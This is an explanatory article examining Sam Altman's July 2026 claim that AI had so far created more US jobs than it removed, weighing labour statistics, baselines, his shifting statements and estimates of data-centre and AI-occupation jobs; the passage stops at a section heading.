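# Sam Altman's claim that AI has so far created more jobs than it has removed

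## What Altman wrote and what "net job-creating" means

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2026 he wrote on the social network X that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far been net job-creating, meaning that it had created more jobs than it had eliminated. The claim drew notice partly because the heads of the leading AI companies, including Altman, had warned for several years of heavy job losses, especially in offices. Economists had searched American employment statistics for an effect of AI, and they disagreed about whether there was one and whether it added or removed jobs. Altman's statement covers only the period up to mid-2026, so a person can accept it and still expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates in the future.

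### The post

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* quotes the words "pretty sure" and the sentence "This is not what I expected" from Altman's post. Altman had described his expectation at a conference in May. According to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, he said he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then.

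The date of the post is uncertain by a day. DoNews' *奥尔特曼称AI迄今创造新就业机会* (2026), a bulletin on a Chinese technology news site, gives 12 July 2026 and is time-stamped 18:02. If that is Beijing time, it was 3:02 a.m. in California, so Altman probably wrote the post on 11 July, California time.

The bulletin also says Altman claimed that some companies blame AI for lay-offs they had already planned, a practice called AI-washing, that real job losses will grow over the next few years, and that AI is creating new occupations. According to a notice under the text, an AI model generated it automatically. These extra claims closely match an older interview. Fortune reported that at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Altman told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that some companies were AI-washing and that AI was also really displacing some workers. In the same coverage, Fortune reported that he predicted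 new kinds of jobs and an impact that would become "palpable" in the next few years. The model probably blended the February remarks into its summary of the July post. The Decoder's quotations don't support attributing them to the post.

Neither account identifies a message or article that Altman was answering. On 7 July, a few days before his post, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), which described how Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had softened their warnings about jobs. The timing is only weak evidence that the article prompted Altman's post.

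The Decoder quotes no figure or study from Altman in support of the claim. The closest he had come to offering evidence was in a CNBC interview in June. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, he said that the companies he knew to have adopted AI most were also hiring most, and that companies blaming AI for lay-offs had generally adopted it least. This is his impression of the firms he happens to know, and he runs an AI company. Even if the pattern held for every firm in the country, it would not settle whether AI had created more jobs than it had removed, because a business with rising sales can afford both more software and more staff, and some of its new customers may have come from competitors that then cut staff.

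In the quoted words, Altman also doesn't specify which country he had in mind, when his count starts, or whether it includes workers such as the electricians who wire data centres. Each of these choices can change whether his claim is true.

### Gross and net, lay-offs and missing hires

AI can add jobs in several ways. Companies hire people to build and run data centres, AI developers take on staff, and a firm whose costs fall because of AI may sell more and need more workers. Gross job creation is the total number of these jobs. Gross job loss is the number of jobs that would exist without AI but don't. Net job creation is gross job creation minus gross job loss, and Altman claims it is above zero.

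People often cite gross figures as if they were net figures. A Barchart article on MetaTrader cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was removing a net total of about 11,000 American jobs a month, alongside a count of 212,000 data-centre construction jobs. The first number is a monthly rate of net loss, while the second is a running total of gains. Wallstreetcn reports a similar total from Goldman, counted from 2022. At 11,000 a month, losses would reach 212,000 in a little over 19 months. A reader also can't subtract the losses from the construction jobs without knowing whether Goldman's net figure already includes those jobs.

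Job losses are harder to count than gains because many leave no event to record. Displacement, the loss of work to AI, includes hiring that never happens as well as lay-offs. Suppose a bank that usually recruits ten junior analysts a year finds that seven can do the work with AI. It dismisses nobody, but three graduates take other jobs or keep looking, and they cannot know that the bank would have hired them. Goldman's estimates cover both dismissals and this slower growth. MEXC's *Is OpenAI's Altman right to be 'delighted'* (2026) gives an earlier estimate that AI reduced American payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month.

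Altman's claim is about the number of jobs, so it should be judged by employment rather than the unemployment rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks (people waiting for recall from a temporary lay-off also count). Someone who gives up looking, retires early or goes back to university is not counted. The unemployment rate can therefore stay low, or even fall, while the number of people in work shrinks. Something similar was happening in the month of Altman's post: unemployment stood at 4.1 per cent in July 2026 while the workforce was getting smaller, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The unemployment rate can also rise while employment grows, if more people start looking for work than find it.

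Research on AI and jobs often refers to an occupation's exposure to AI, which is the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people already use AI for. Translators and programmers have high exposure, and roofers have low exposure. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean an occupation will lose jobs, because the same software that could replace a programmer could also reduce the labor cost of each program, and so increase demand for programmers.

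### The baseline

To say that AI has created or removed jobs, one needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without it. The number has to be estimated because nobody can observe what US employment would have been if ChatGPT had never appeared.

An invented example shows how much depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 jobs at the start of a year and 1,010,000 at the end, and 12,000 people now work in jobs that AI created. Two economists agree on these figures but disagree about how much employment would have grown otherwise. The first estimates 5,000 jobs, because the population is ageing and immigration has dropped. The second estimates 20,000 by extending the previous decade's trend.

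| | First economist | Second economist |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the end of the year | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Baseline: jobs without AI | 1,005,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Net effect of AI | +5,000 | −10,000 |
| Jobs AI created (gross) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Jobs missing because of AI (gross) | 7,000 | 22,000 |

The net effect is the actual total minus the baseline. If AI created 12,000 jobs and the net effect is a gain of 5,000, then 7,000 jobs that would have existed without AI must be missing, as the last row shows. The dispute is therefore about the baseline, and counting existing jobs more carefully cannot settle it because the baseline is hypothetical.

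Goldman's earlier estimate of 16,000 US jobs lost a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about an eighth of one per cent of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. An economist whose baseline for total employment was too high by that much would find the same loss even if AI had no effect. The starting date also matters. The Decoder cites a study by several universities that places the start of the slump among programmers and copywriters in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. An estimate that measures from the hiring peak before the slump and attributes the whole fall to AI would therefore include losses that AI did not cause.

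Many researchers avoid the need for a baseline for the whole economy by comparing workers in exposed occupations with otherwise similar workers in less exposed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, and his colleagues used this method and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment for early-career workers in exposed jobs. A relative fall can occur without any loss of jobs. If employment stays at 100 in the exposed group and rises from 100 to 115 in the other, the exposed group has fallen by 13 per cent relative to the other. Such comparisons are better than national totals at detecting an effect of AI on particular workers, but they do not by themselves yield the net figure that Altman's claim is about.

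### Where the numbers come from

Five kinds of data supply most of the evidence, and each has a different blind spot.

Household surveys ask people about their own work. In the main American one, the Current Population Survey, government interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. It covers the self-employed and people without work, and it records occupations, which makes it well suited to studies of exposure to AI. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a university policy research centre, used it to look for changes in the mix of occupations and in how long people stay unemployed. However, the sample contains few people in narrow groups such as 23-year-old programmers, so even a sharp change in one of these groups can be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

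Smaller polls can include direct questions about AI. Jeffrey C. Dixon describes one in Fortune that covered 1,250 employed adults. Six per cent of them had found a role that AI created between 2023 and 2026, and the headline puts job loss at about 3 per cent. These figures don't establish a net gain, because a sample of employed people leaves out those who lost a job and have not found another, and workers often cannot be sure that AI was the cause.

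Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of businesses and public bodies how many people they pay, and uses the answers to estimate the headline figure for jobs gained or lost. The survey leaves out the self-employed, counts a person with two jobs twice, and does not record occupations. The Bureau also revises its first estimates as fuller records arrive. In February 2026 it revised the American job gain for 2025 down to 181,000. Fortune reports that Brynjolfsson took this revision as a hint that output had begun to grow without jobs. Private payroll companies record each worker's age and job title, but only for the firms that are their customers.

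Job postings, which researchers collect from recruitment sites, show what employers are looking for before they hire anyone. They can therefore give early warning of a fall in hiring, which lay-off figures leave out. But the number of postings can differ from the number of hires. Some employers leave advertisements up with no plan to fill the jobs, others use one advertisement for several jobs, and employers fill many jobs through personal contacts without advertising them.

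Online career histories are the profiles people keep on professional networks such as LinkedIn. Firms such as Revelio Labs collect millions of them to follow workers from one employer to the next. They can also match these histories to other records. For example, Wallstreetcn describes a project in which Revelio and the financial technology company Ramp tracked AI spending and headcount at nearly 22,000 American businesses. Office workers keep such profiles far more often than cleaners or builders do, and people tend to announce a new job promptly but report losing one late or never.

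Finally, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies announced lay-offs along with the reasons employers give. MEXC reports that the consultancy's count of cuts linked to AI in 2026 had reached nearly 50,000 by late May. The tally covers only gross job losses. It relies on employers' explanations, so it may include cuts that employers blame on AI but made for other reasons, a practice known as AI-washing. It also misses reduced hiring, such as when a bank recruits seven analysts instead of its usual ten.

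These numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people a month and hire around five million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if all of Challenger's AI-linked cuts had fallen within four months, they would amount to about 0.7 per cent of the lay-offs in that time. Goldman's 16,000 a month is roughly one per cent of monthly lay-offs, or a third of one per cent of hires. An effect of that size matters to the people affected, but it is too small to pick out of the national totals by eye. Likewise, AI could have created somewhat more jobs than it removed, as Altman believes, without visibly raising total employment.

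### Three readings of the record

Economists are similarly divided about the future. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. There are also three positions on how AI had already affected the number of jobs by mid-2026.

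Altman's view is that the jobs in building, selling and using AI outnumber those it has removed. An estimate by *The Economist* of a million jobs lends support to this view.

On the second, AI has had no measurable effect on total employment. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune essentially this, and Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics suggests the same in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), which describes clear effects on share prices and investment but only faint ones on labour markets.

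On the third, which Goldman's estimates support, AI has already caused a modest net loss of jobs, mostly among young and entry-level workers and more through reduced hiring than lay-offs.

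## How Altman's account of AI and jobs changed, 2023 to 2026

Altman had been talking about AI and jobs for more than ten years before the July post. By 2024 he was predicting both that AI would eliminate many existing jobs and that people would find new work. In 2026 he gave up his prediction about how soon the job losses would come, but he still expected people to find new work.

### Forecasts of lost jobs, 2023 to March 2026

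Altman's early remarks were his bleakest. In 2014 he warned of "a new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero", according to the economics writer Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *AI's big messaging pivot*. In 2023 he told *The Atlantic* that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", Mind Matters' *OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports. He was complaining about people in his industry who "pretend" that AI will only ever supplement workers. In that remark he predicted gross job loss, but he gave no number or date and did not say whether new jobs would make up for the old ones.

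Altman soon addressed that last point. Smith quotes him writing in 2024, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", but he added that the new activities might not look like real jobs to people today. In June 2025, on his brother Jack's podcast, he said that "a lot of jobs will go away" and that people have always been good at finding new things to do. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats this remark as part of the warning he later reversed, but its second half is optimistic.

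Altman gave a longer answer on 22 July 2025 at a conference on bank regulation hosted by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records him saying that "no one knows what happens next". He then predicted that "entire classes of jobs will go away", that entirely new classes would appear, and that the result would resemble most of history.

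Later an economist from Deutsche Bank asked Altman where the losses would fall. He began by saying that the world was badly short of labour, and gave the example of patients who wait an hour to see a doctor. He then said some areas would be "totally, totally gone". His one example was customer support, where he said AI could already do everything a human agent could. In the TIME article *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Schneid (2026) presents the phrase as a forecast about entire job categories. That is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves out how narrow the example was and that Altman had just described a labour shortage.

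In the same answer, Altman said that programmers had become ten times as productive and that the world wanted a hundred or even a thousand times more software. Taken literally, a hundredfold increase implies ten times as many programmers, though he spoke of higher pay, not more jobs. He was more concerned about physical work, where he expected a wave of robots in three to seven years that society would have to "reckon with".

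He repeated the two-sided forecast that August, saying on a podcast that some classes of jobs would "totally go away" but that a new graduate should feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*).

On 11 March 2026, Altman raised a different worry at an infrastructure summit run by the asset manager BlackRock. He said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, which would shift if people in many occupations found it hard to "outwork a GPU" (the kind of chip that runs AI models). He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman also described founders in India trying to build companies with no employees, and predicted that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". His remark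 about labour and capital concerns bargaining power as well as the number of jobs, and it is compatible with net job creation, because workers who compete with cheap software could all keep their jobs and still have to accept lower pay.

### The change of tone in 2026

Altman began to speak differently some weeks before the reversal that press accounts usually date to late May. Around the start of May, he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and was not building "entities to replace them" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*).

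On 26 May he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, by video link, that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talked about. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, notes that he cited no job numbers. It also lists companies, including the Commonwealth Bank, that had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

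He was more hesitant on 1 June, in an interview that CNBC (2026) transcribed. Asked what had changed his mind, he began, "I should say I'm not sure." OpenAI's earlier publicity had said that one of its models outperformed professionals across 44 occupations, and Altman now wished it had said "at small tasks in 44 occupations". The distinction matters for jobs because an employer can't replace an accountant with a system that only does some of an accountant's smaller tasks well.

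By 9 July he sounded surer, saying in a second interview, also transcribed by CNBC (2026), that there had been "very little job loss that I can see so far". Two or three days later he posted that AI had been net job-creating. The interview was about gross job loss and the post about the net figure, but the claims are closely related, because if AI had removed almost no jobs, even a modest number of new ones would make the balance positive. The weak point is "that I can see", since a chief executive who talks to other chief executives can see lay-offs much more easily than vacancies that nobody opened.

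Later in July Altman told another podcast that people would be "much busier" than they expected in a world with superintelligent AI, and that he did not expect AI to bring a short working week (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*). Earlier in the year OpenAI had published a policy paper calling for a 32-hour week, so that AI would produce leisure instead of unemployment, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The forecast and the proposal do not strictly conflict, but a company would have more reason to propose sharing out work if it expected a shortage of it, an "apocalypse" in the sense used in May.

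### His reasons for having been wrong

In Sydney, Altman's main reason was that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a note that the reply came from "Sam's AI". He then went back to answering some of them himself, and concluded that many jobs have a "human part" that AI cannot replace. If he is right, this limits how many jobs AI can remove, however capable it becomes. That would permanently reduce gross job losses and so affect net employment.

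Altman's experiment is weak evidence for this. People who write to the head of OpenAI may want a reply from him but not care who handles a complaint about a parcel. In 2025 Altman told a Federal Reserve audience that it did not bother him "at all" to get customer support from an AI, but in June 2026 he told CNBC that people who buy a product want to talk to a person at the company. Smith has seen passengers pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid a human driver.

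The idea wasn't new to Altman in May either, though he may have come to give it more weight. At the Federal Reserve he had said he wanted a human doctor, even though he believed ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published a month before Sydney, lists customers' wish for human contact as one reason an occupation may survive when AI can do many of its tasks.

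In the June interview he added that he had underestimated how "jagged" AI models would be, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. They were bad at supervising long and complex work, so a skilled person using a model could produce far more than either could alone. He expected this to last "much longer". But this limitation was specific to the models of the time, and it mostly affects when jobs disappear. In March he had predicted that AI agents would very soon handle tasks lasting several days or weeks. The more they can do this, the less the limitation protects workers.

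The reason he gave in August concerns only the speed of change. He told the podcast host David Senra that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought the software business would be "up for grabs right away". He said he was wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", with customers staying with the same suppliers and using their tools in the same way. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes the passage, which is about competition between software companies. Applying it to jobs is an inference, though a natural one. A firm that adopts AI five years late can still cut staff when it does. Inertia also delays the new products and companies that might employ people, so it gives little indication of whether gains or losses will be larger. Altman thought inertia was "probably a good feature of human society", according to the Washington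 Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026).

Only one of Altman's reasons concerns jobs that companies have added, his remark that the heaviest adopters of AI were also hiring the most. The others explain why AI has removed fewer jobs than he feared, or has removed them more slowly. Those reasons could all be correct and the July post could still be false, because AI could have removed fewer jobs than he feared but still more than it created.

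### What he did not retract

Altman never said the danger had passed. In Sydney he defended his old warnings, saying that job loss was a real risk and that "it still may" happen. In June he said people were "right to be anxious" about AI.

In October 2026, three months after the post, Altman again predicted upheaval. He told an interviewer from Stanford's Graduate School of Business that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, faster and more cheaply than people, and would entirely take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least in their present form. He thought this would take longer than many people expected. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*, reports that he urged students to respond by starting new kinds of business. Apart from the slower timetable, his prediction was close to what he had said at the Federal Reserve fifteen months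 earlier. Smith had already called the shift "more evolution than revolution" in the spring.

Altman withdrew his expectation that AI would have eliminated many entry-level office jobs by 2026. His 2023 statement that jobs would go away gave no date, so it has not been disproved.

Altman also tends to compare what has happened to jobs so far with a harsher forecast than the best-known one, Amodei's. In the July interview he contrasted the lack of job losses with predictions that "50 percent of the jobs" would go, and on Senra's podcast he said such predictions were about the next year. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A calm labour market in July 2026 is some evidence against that, but little more than one of the five years had passed.

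### Whether the change served commercial interest

Other executives were changing their message at about the same time. *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026), a July article in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes several cases. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that if companies made people more productive faster than they automated work, there should "in theory" be more jobs in the future. Meta had begun laying off 8,000 people in May. Andy Jassy of Amazon announced in 2025 that AI would reduce the company's headcount, but by February 2026 he was talking about its potential to create jobs. Amazon says its subsequent 16,000 lay-offs were meant to remove layers of management and revive its culture, and had nothing to do with AI.

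Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, fits the pattern less well because he had long predicted that AI would create jobs. In June he went further and said it could cause a shortage of workers. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, had also been dismissing the panic since at least late 2025, according to Rogelberg. The apparent change of mood may therefore come partly from optimists getting more attention.

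David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered Bindley two explanations. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not changing as fast as they had expected, or realised that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. Both could be true of the same person.

There is good evidence that OpenAI had the second consideration in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* cites an NBC poll in which only 26 per cent viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively, and adds that residents had been surprisingly successful in blocking new data centres. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*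 (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, asked the industry's leaders to tone down their rhetoric in mid-April, more than five weeks before Altman announced in Sydney that he had changed his mind. Altman openly acknowledged the problem in June, when he called it "a terrible message" to tell people that half or more of all jobs would vanish while the company responsible became the most valuable in the world.

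OpenAI's approaching stock-market listing is weaker evidence, although Rogelberg and others put it first. Reuters reported in May that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. On 9 July, Altman said he didn't know whether the company would go public that year. It is also unclear which message about jobs suits a listing better. Smith points out that talk of replacing workers may appeal to investors and to corporate customers who hope to save on wages. Anthropic was also preparing to list, yet in the week of Altman's Sydney appearance its co-founder Chris Olah spoke of "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

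That contrast suggests rivalry was another motive. Smith reports a theory that OpenAI wanted to present itself as the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic, which seemed to have overtaken it in revenue and valuation. He also thinks AI companies had reason to reassure politicians who were considering tighter regulation, or even nationalisation.

Autor's first explanation has support from outside the AI industry. Bindley reports that in surveys of chief executives by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share who believed AI investment would lead to significant cuts in headcount fell from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026. Most chief executives buy AI rather than sell it, so they have little to gain from improving its reputation. Some seem to have learned from experience. Jim Farley of Ford had said that AI would replace "literally half" of American white-collar workers,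 but Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because of worries about the quality of automated work.

However, the survey does not show that these executives expect AI to create jobs. A chief executive who plans to leave a few vacancies unfilled each year could truthfully say that no significant cut is coming. Others may have been disappointed by the technology and may want to reassure their staff.

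Commercial motives can also explain the earlier warnings. An article in The Next Web argues that predictions of mass unemployment made AI companies' products seem very powerful and gave employers an excuse for lay-offs that were really meant to free up money for AI. Self-interest is therefore as much a reason to doubt Altman's pessimism in 2023 as his optimism in 2026. His remarks in October are also hard to explain as reassurance, since he told students that AI would take over much of the work people do now.

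Altman's claim could be self-serving and still be true, but his motives affect how much anyone should rely on his word. They would matter less for a study with published data, because economists could check the figures. Altman offered only his impression, so the post adds very little to the evidence on either side.

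## The case that AI has created more jobs than it has removed

Altman gave no figures. Eight weeks after his post, on 4 September 2026, The Economist estimated in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* that AI had created about a million jobs in the United States. Employers had blamed AI for roughly 200,000 lay-offs since mid-2023. The magazine thought the new jobs also appeared to outweigh slower hiring in many back-office roles. It quoted Kory Kantenga, LinkedIn's head of economic research for the Americas: "To date, the evidence suggests that AI has been a net job creator."

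Only in May, the same magazine had run a cover article called *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), though even then it noted that employment in rich countries was close to a record high. On the day of the September article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the country had gained 162,000 jobs in August, far more than forecasters expected. The Economist added that unemployment, at 4.1 per cent, was lower than in almost nine-tenths of months in the past half-century, and that young people's unemployment was unusually close to everyone else's.

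Those figures make a large net loss of jobs unlikely, but they would look much the same if AI had had no effect. Noah Smith drew a further inference from them in a September essay for Noahpinion. He pointed out that the other recent shocks to the American economy, such as tariffs and the war with Iran, should have reduced employment. If AI was also destroying many jobs, something must have been offsetting all of these losses, and he suggested that it was AI itself. However, this argument works only if AI's gross job losses are large, because otherwise there is little to offset. The case therefore depends on counting the new jobs directly. The Economist found new jobs in building and equipping data centres, in new AI occupations, and in older occupations that AI has made more productive.

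### Construction and equipment

AI companies need buildings, power lines and cooling systems, and people have to build and install them. Goldman Sachs calculates that annual spending on the equipment behind AI, from chips to power supply, is about $500 billion higher than in 2022, according to The Economist. Goldman Sachs separately estimates that AI investment within the United States will be $581 billion in 2026. These sums don't reliably show how many American jobs the spending supports, because a large share goes to chips, and factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips.

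The Economist therefore looked at employment in five industries at the centre of the building boom, ranging from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing. It compared the number of people they employ with the number they would employ if they had grown only as fast as construction and manufacturing in general. If an industry had 1,000,000 workers in 2023 and the wider trend was 4 per cent growth, for example, any jobs beyond 1,040,000 would be above trend. The magazine estimated that the five industries together had added about 320,000 above-trend jobs since 2023. It conceded that AI did not create all of them, because grid upgrades and other new factories also need electricians and transformers.

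In March, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) reported 216,000 more jobs since 2022 in the kinds of construction that data centres depend on. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the bank's figure at 212,000 by the end of May, with about 9,000 jobs added each month. The total should have risen since March, so the bank probably changed its method or used revised data. Goldman's count includes electrical contractors, installers of heating and cooling systems, and builders of utilities and commercial property. The Economist's five industries also include electrical contractors, so the two estimates overlap. The Economist's estimate is larger at least partly because it includes factories that make the equipment.

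Rising pay is some evidence that demand from builders is behind this growth. In the year to June, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors. Employers wouldn't have needed to raise wages so much if these industries had grown faster than their trend because more workers had become available. Donald Leavens, an economist at a trade association for electrical manufacturers, asked the head of a transformer factory what help she needed most, and she asked him to come and run one of her production lines.

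Job advertisements show the same pressure. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the recruitment site Indeed, found that postings related to data centres had more than doubled in two years, while all American postings fell by about 12 per cent. Advertised hourly pay for installation and maintenance jobs was 42 per cent, or about $10, higher at data centres than for similar jobs elsewhere. The Economist cites this premium, but it was only 12 per cent among jobs advertised with an annual salary.

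Indeed's figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. Indeed counted every job posting with the words "data center" in its title or description, so the count includes some unrelated jobs and misses relevant ones that use other words. Even after doubling, these postings made up only about six in every thousand job postings.

The shortage of construction workers also weakens the case somewhat. In November 2025 the industry was short of about 439,000 workers, and data-centre projects paid up to 30 per cent more than other building work, according to ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Without AI, some of the electricians who took those jobs would still have had work, wiring hospitals or flats for less pay.

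The largest count in this group is LinkedIn's estimate, reported by The Economist, that data centres created nearly half a million American jobs between 2023 and 2025. The estimate probably covers more than the people who work inside the buildings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) puts total employment in American data centres at 501,000 in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. If LinkedIn had counted only those workers, their number would have almost doubled in two years, after taking seven years to grow by about 60 per cent. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) includes off-site jobs in its worldwide figure of more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs in a year, and lists software engineer and "data specialist" among the common job titles of those hired.

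Research on individual places also suggests that running a data centre takes few people. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares areas where a data centre had opened with areas where a company had announced one and then cancelled it. This is fairer than a comparison with all other areas, because places that get data centres were already growing faster. The paper reports that an area's first large data centre raised employment in data processing by 56 per cent over ten years, but that the measured gains in a typical county came to only about 100 to 200 jobs.

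Most of the jobs in this group must therefore be in building and equipping data centres, and many will end when construction does. CBS News reports that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group formed by Meta, forecasts 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones. The temporary nature of these jobs matters a great deal for forecasts, but it does not count against Altman's claim about jobs so far, because an electrician on a two-year project is employed while the project lasts.

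### AI occupations

The second and largest group consists of office and research jobs. The Economist compared growth since 2022 in the professional occupations closest to AI (engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists) with growth in professional employment overall. These occupations had gained roughly 730,000 more jobs than the wider trend would predict. The magazine again conceded that AI did not create all of them, saying only that it had "almost certainly created quite a few". The count covers whole occupations, so it includes engineers who design bridges and developers who maintain bank payment systems.

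Software developer jobs have grown as a share of all American employment, even though AI now writes a lot of code. In his Noahpinion essay, Smith explains that developers now decide what the AI should write, check the results and fit the code into products, while others work on AI itself. He also reports that some organisations that replaced engineers with AI had to hire many of them back.

LinkedIn tried to count AI jobs by job title and found about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs in the United States between 2023 and 2025, including AI engineers, heads of AI, and "forward-deployed" engineers, who adapt AI systems for particular customers. The Economist describes these as jobs, but CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* describes them as 639,000 job postings, of which 75,000 were for AI engineers. An excerpt from *The Wall Street Journal* on the website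 Human Progress also traces the figure to job-posting data, and adds that the figure excludes temporary construction work. If LinkedIn counted postings, the number of people hired could be higher or lower.

Many of these jobs may also be less substantial than the title "head of AI" suggests. LinkedIn counted 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide over the same period, and about 774,000 of them were for data annotators, who label the material that AI systems learn from and judge their answers. If the American mix were similar, about 380,000 of the 640,000 jobs would be for annotators. Much annotation is freelance work that people do for a few hours a week alongside something else. Someone who already had a job and labels images in the evening does not add to the number of people employed.

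Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group that studies jobs and skills, addressed the question of cause more directly. In preliminary research that The Economist describes, he searched a large database of career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI. He counted jobs at AI companies and AI-specific roles at other companies. By this method, roughly 1 per cent of American professional jobs are AI jobs, rising to 4 to 5 per cent in computing and the life sciences, where some researchers use AI to look for new drugs.

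The magazine translates Levanon's 1 per cent into "on the order of one million positions", which seems high. About 70 million Americans work in what the Bureau of Labor Statistics broadly groups as management and professional occupations, and 1 per cent of that is 700,000. To reach a million, the share would have to be nearer 1.4 per cent, or Levanon would have to be using a wider definition of professional jobs.

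Levanon's approach has an advantage over the above-trend estimate because it leaves out the bridge designer. But a job that would not exist without AI is not always an additional job. Without AI, a bank that appoints an AI engineer might have hired an engineer to work on its mobile app instead. Some employers have also given fashionable new titles to people who were already doing similar work. His method therefore measures gross job creation and probably overstates it.

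### Occupations that AI makes more productive

The third group consists of people in older occupations who get more done with AI. If a law firm can draft contracts faster and charge less, it may attract enough extra business to need more staff. The Economist's examples are paralegals, whose numbers rose by about 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and market-research analysts, whose numbers rose by 6 per cent. Average employment growth across the country was around 2.5 per cent over the same period. Many people had expected AI to damage both occupations.

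The magazine gives no total for this group, but its examples are small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 370,000 paralegals and 900,000 market-research analysts. Growth beyond the national average would therefore be about 30,000 jobs in each occupation, or 60,000 together. It is also unclear whether AI caused this growth, since law firms may simply have had more cases. And because these two occupations were chosen for their growth, they are weak evidence about the many others that use AI.

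Goldman's economists tested the idea more systematically. They separated occupations in which AI can replace workers from those in which it mainly helps them, using an index of how much a job still needs human judgement, creativity or personal contact. For example, customer-service staff and interior designers can both use AI for many of their tasks, but designers also have to visit sites and deal with unpredictable problems. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) reports that AI had added about 9,000 jobs a month over the previous year in the occupations it helps, or roughly 108,000 in total. This supports this part of the argument better than the paralegal example does, but the same study found a net loss of jobs overall.

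In a separate study of two years of government data, Levanon also found that professional jobs in management, engineering, science and law were growing while clerical jobs in data entry and bookkeeping were shrinking quickly, according to a summary of Fast Company's *AI was supposed to put white-collar professionals at risk*. He compared each occupation's growth with its industry's average, so the loss of clerical jobs was not merely the result of decline at the companies that employed clerks.

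### What could add up to a million

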